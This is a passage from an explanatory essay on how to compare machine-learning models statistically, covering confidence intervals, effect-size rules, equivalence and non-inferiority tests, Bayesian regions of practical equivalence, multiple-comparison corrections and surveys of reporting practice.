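A reader who only checks whether a 95% interval includes zero is doing a significance test, and learns only whether the difference is significant. Berrar acknowledges this danger and also mentions an objection from the psychologist Joel Levin, who sees no good reason to prefer any one confidence level. A confidence curve removes the need to choose a level, but a reader can still use it as a significance test by looking up the p-value at zero.

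Savalei and Dunn (2015), in *Is the call to abandon p-values the red herring of the replicability crisis?*, questioned a proposal that psychologists report only confidence intervals. They concluded there was no empirical evidence that giving up p-values would make psychological research more credible or easier to replicate.

Berrar applied both approaches to the same results, from three classifiers and a guessing baseline on 14 datasets. One imaginary researcher used a rank-based test. Random forest was significantly better than CART when she left out the guessing baseline, but not when she also left out the four artificial datasets. A second imaginary researcher read confidence curves for each dataset separately. Berrar then generated 1,000 new versions of each artificial dataset to check the second researcher's conclusions.

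Most of the researcher's conclusions held up on new data. On one dataset, CART had beaten guessing by 4 points, with an interval from −11 to 19. He took this for a real advantage, and the new data confirmed it. On another dataset, he saw no substantial difference between random forest and CART, but random forest turned out to be better.

This gives mild support to replacing tests with estimation. But there were only four datasets, all artificial, and Berrar interpreted the curves himself. He also gave no rule for how much two curves may overlap before the difference stops mattering. Another reader could reasonably draw no conclusion from an interval of −11 to 19. Berrar accepts that readers will disagree, which is fine in a scientific discussion, but a team choosing between A and B needs a rule.

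### Effect sizes without intervals

In 2015 the journal *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* banned significance tests and confidence intervals, and asked for effect sizes and other descriptive statistics instead. Ronald Fricker and colleagues later examined the 31 articles it published in 2016. They found several cases in which the data would not have supported the claims if the authors had considered statistical significance. Readers would mostly have missed this, because the articles left out the figures needed to check.

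Without a similar count from before the ban, nobody can tell whether overclaiming became more common. The ban also provides little evidence about Berrar's proposal, since he wants intervals. It illustrates the risk of reporting the size of an effect without its precision.

Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, compared two ways of preparing a model to learn new tasks from a few examples. Pre-training trains an ordinary network on all the available data, then refits only its last layer for each new task. MAML, a form of meta-learning, trains the network so that a few small adjustments are enough for a new task. Each comparison used 300 to 500 tasks, with the task as the unit of analysis.

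Their decision rule uses Cohen's d alone:

1. Calculate d, using the pooled standard deviation of accuracy across tasks.
2. Divide one percentage point by the same standard deviation. This gives the cut-off, which was usually about 0.06.
3. Declare a winner if d is further from zero than the cut-off, and otherwise report no difference.

Miranda and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that, with hundreds of tasks, tests and confidence intervals would reject the null hypothesis for tiny differences. They add that researchers can't manipulate an effect size by choosing a convenient sample size. They admit that their one-point cut-off is arbitrary, but so is the 0.05 threshold for significance, and one point is roughly the gain that papers at machine-learning conferences need to show.

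Both sides of the comparison contain the same standard deviation, so it cancels, and the rule reduces to whether the gap in accuracy is more than one point. This is why a d of 0.577 on one dataset counts as no difference, while a d of 0.053 on another counts as a win for pre-training. On the first dataset, the scores must have varied so little that 0.577 standard deviations came to less than a point.

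A one-point margin is a sensible idea, but the rule ignores how precisely the experiment measured the gap. Suppose the two methods were equally good and each faced 300 independently drawn tasks. The standard error of d would be √(2/300) = 0.08, which is larger than the cut-off, and the rule would declare a winner in about 46% of comparisons. With only 30 tasks it would do so in about 82%. So sample size does matter, and a researcher who wanted a winner could improve the odds by testing on fewer tasks. (If both methods faced the same tasks, the noise would probably be smaller, but the rule would still take no account of it.)

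Miranda and colleagues used different training seeds to repeat a comparison of pre-training and MAML on Meta-Dataset, a large collection of image tasks. Pre-training beat the version of MAML with five adjustment steps in one of four comparisons, and the other three showed no difference.

The main finding is that MAML does better on more varied datasets, where it won 18 to 6 under the rule. With 300 independent tasks per method, a 95% interval for d extends about 0.16 either side of the estimate. Only 6 of the 24 wins have a d further from zero than that, and all 6 are wins for MAML, so the direction of the finding may well be right. But the whole interval lies beyond the one-point margin in only about four of those 6.

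### The smallest difference that matters

The remedy is to keep a margin like the one-point cut-off and compare the whole interval with it. The margin should be the smallest difference that would change a decision, and the researcher should set it before seeing the results.

The team choosing between A and B can use costs to set the margin, the smallest difference in accuracy that matters. Suppose each wrong answer costs 20 cents to correct and A costs an extra dollar per thousand answers. A then has to make five fewer mistakes per thousand than B to break even, so the margin is half a percentage point.

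To show that two models perform alike, a researcher needs an equivalence test, which reverses the usual burden of proof. It starts by assuming that the difference is at least as large as the margin, and the data have to show otherwise. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests. Suppose a third model, C, leads B by 0.1 points over five paired runs, with the same standard error of 0.13 as before:

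1. Test the hypothesis that C is worse than B by half a point or more. The test statistic is (0.1 + 0.5)/0.13 = 4.6, and p is 0.005.
2. Test the hypothesis that C is better than B by half a point or more. The test statistic is (0.1 − 0.5)/0.13 = −3.1, and p is 0.019.
3. Conclude that the models are equivalent if both p-values are below 0.05.

Both tests have to succeed, so running two requires no correction. The procedure gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% interval, here −0.18 to 0.38, lies entirely between −0.5 and 0.5. Krishnamachari uses the 95% interval instead, which is a little stricter.

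Comparing the interval with both zero and the margin gives four outcomes. The table shows them for models compared with B, with a margin of half a point and the same scatter between paired runs. The first row is the comparison of A and B, and the other rows are invented.

| Outcome | Paired runs | Lead over B | 95% interval | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly better | 5 | 0.9 | 0.54 to 1.26 | Yes |
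| Equivalent | 5 | 0.1 | −0.26 to 0.46 | No |
| Better, but trivially | 20 | 0.2 | 0.06 to 0.34 | Yes |
| Undecided | 5 | 0.3 | −0.06 to 0.66 | No |
| Undecided | 5 | 0.4 | 0.04 to 0.76 | Yes |

The last column is a poor guide to what the team should do, because "significant" can describe a model that is worth buying, one that isn't, or one that needs more runs. Similarly, a result can be "not significant" because the models are proven to be tied or because the experiment was too small to tell.

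The trivial lead needed more than five runs because its interval has to fit between zero and half a point, and five runs give an interval 0.72 points wide. With the same scatter, the interval fits only with eight or more runs.

A pilot experiment in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gave an undecided result. Afrin and Shihab fine-tuned a small language model on pairs of answers, selecting the training examples either at random or with a preference for those on which automatic judges disagreed. They scored the trained models with another judge that had not been used in training. Over three paired seeds, selecting by disagreement raised the score by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, a mean of 0.023 with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069.

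The sign-flip test gives p = 0.25, the lowest value possible with three pairs, but a reader who saw only that result might conclude that the method makes no difference. The effect size alone could mislead in the other direction, because a d_z of 1.26 is "very large" on two of the scales in recent machine-learning papers. Afrin and Shihab write that the pilot neither establishes a benefit nor rules out an important one, and that a claim of equivalence would need a margin fixed beforehand. For any margin below about 0.07, three times the average gain, the result would be undecided.

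If the pilot's mean and standard deviation were exactly right, about eight seeds would give an 80% chance of a significant result. But a standard deviation estimated from three seeds is very imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from about half the observed value to six times that, so eight seeds could be far too few.

Some comparisons need only one side of the margin. If a new model uses fewer resources than the old one, the team only has to know that it isn't much worse. This non-inferiority claim holds if the whole interval lies above minus the margin. Krishnamachari gives the example of a job scheduler that uses 40% less computing power than its rival, where a difference of up to 2% in average completion time counts as "the same". The interval runs from −1.1% to 1.4%, so it also meets the stricter standard of equivalence.

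The weak point of this approach is the margin. If the team had chosen 0.3 points instead of 0.5, C would no longer be equivalent to B, so a researcher who picks the margin after seeing the interval can often choose the conclusion too. Krishnamachari recommends basing the margin on something outside the experiment, such as an energy budget or a service agreement, rather than choosing a round number. This is hard for a paper about a general-purpose method, whose users have different costs, but the author can report the interval and let readers apply their own margins.

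Comparing an interval with a margin gives Berrar most of what he wants, since nobody has to test for a difference of zero. But it is still a form of testing, only with a hypothesis that the team cares about.

### The Bayesian version

The Bayesian counterpart of the margin is the region of practical equivalence around zero. Williams calculates how much of the posterior lies inside, above and below this region. If one of these shares is at least 95%, Williams draws the corresponding conclusion, and otherwise the comparison is undecided.

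With a flat prior and a region of practical equivalence from −0.5 to 0.5 points, the probability that A is better than B by more than half a point is 98%, so A is practically better. The probability that C and B differ by less than half a point is also 98%, so they are practically equivalent. The interval led to the same conclusions, and the probabilities come from the same t distribution as the p-values of the one-sided tests.

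Williams gives an example in which a Bayesian analysis and the ordinary test lead to different conclusions. A graph neural network and a language model had to pick the natural sentence from each of 1,000 pairs of sentences mixing Danish and English. The network alone was right on 198 pairs, and the language model alone was right on 159. McNemar's test gives p = 0.045, which is just significant. The Bayesian analysis is inconclusive, with a 57% probability that the network is practically better and a 43% probability that the two are equivalent.

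Most of the disagreement comes from the region of equivalence. Williams defines it using the 357 pairs on which exactly one system was right, and treats the systems as equivalent if each wins between 45% and 55% of these. An ordinary 95% interval for the language model's share runs from 39% to 50%, which crosses the region's lower limit of 45%, so that comparison would also be undecided.

The region is also wider than it seems. A split of 55% to 45% on those 357 pairs is a gap of 3.6 points in accuracy over all 1,000, which many users would consider important. If the systems had disagreed on only ten pairs, the same split would have been a gap of 0.1 points. The region comes from a default of 0.1 standard deviations, as in Autorank. Williams says that researchers may be able to use knowledge of the problem to set the region when the units are meaningful, as they were here.

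His other example compares classifiers that detect whether a mouse is visible in a video. The posterior probability that logistic regression, a simple statistical model, was practically better than a support vector machine, another standard classifier, rounded to 1.0. The ordinary t-test gave p = 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹. But the scores measured how well each classifier's predicted probabilities matched the actual outcomes, and support vector machines are known to produce badly calibrated probabilities. After Williams applied a standard correction to all the classifiers, the comparison was undecided. He could not have detected this problem from the posterior or the p-value, because both describe only the noise in the scores.

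### Many comparisons

Testing many pairs of models raises the number of false alarms. In 20 independent tests of models that are all equally good, the chance of at least one significant result is 64% with a cut-off of 5%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of tests.

Chandrahas's reanalysis of the published accuracies of nine language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions, shows how much a correction for multiple comparisons can matter. He compared all 36 pairs of models using Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 36, the next by 35 and so on, and never lets a corrected value fall below the one before it. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant, each with a corrected p-value of 0.065. Without the correction, their p-values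 would have been about 0.02 or 0.03. Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test because the individual answers were not public, and a paired test might well have found some of these gaps significant.

Replacing tests with intervals doesn't remove the problem of multiple comparisons. Of 36 separate 95% intervals, about two will miss the true difference on average. The Bonferroni correction would make each interval 63% wider to give a 95% chance that all 36 contain the true differences. Berrar advises against such adjustments when comparing classifiers. This advice is reasonable for a reader interested in one pair chosen beforehand, but bad for an author who picks the largest of 36 differences to report in the abstract, because that difference is probably an overestimate and its interval will be centred too high.

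Williams thinks that multiple comparisons are less of a problem for Bayesians. He cites the statistician Andrew Gelman and colleagues, who rarely believe that a difference is exactly zero and so worry little about falsely rejecting that hypothesis. A region of practical equivalence also filters out small leads. But with a flat prior, each posterior interval is the same as the corresponding confidence interval, and the largest of 36 gaps between models is overestimated just as much.

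A hierarchical model would give real protection. It assumes that the effects of all the models come from a common distribution, and it pulls extreme estimates towards the average. Williams sees merit in this but prefers the simpler approach of comparing every model with one reference model. That would reduce the 36 comparisons to 8, which helps whichever statistics the researcher uses.

### What researchers report

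Researchers often make no formal comparison, although the debate assumes that they do. Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018), in *NIPS – Not Even Wrong?*, reviewed 121 papers from the 2017 NeurIPS conference, all proposing methods for learning from labelled examples. Only 3% compared the new method formally with its rivals, for example with a significance test. About 32% gave confidence intervals for performance, possibly including a few of the 3%, but none of these explained how the intervals were calculated.

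Király and colleagues accept the usual criticisms of significance tests, but regard them as criticisms of misuse. They don't think these excuse authors from making a quantitative comparison. The review was lenient, checking only whether a comparison was present, not whether it was correct.

More recent figures are not much better. In a 2025 paper, Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks and found that about 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The 2018 review covered a different kind of paper, so the two figures don't show a trend. Williams wrote in 2026 that only one of five papers he had recently reviewed for a leading conference compared models satisfactorily. Five papers is a small sample, but his impression matches Chandrahas's complaint about evaluations of language models.

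The NeurIPS author checklist has an item on statistical significance. Williams notes that the item mainly concerns error bars for each method, which ignore the pairing. An author could therefore satisfy it without reporting the interval for the difference, which a team needs to choose between A and B.
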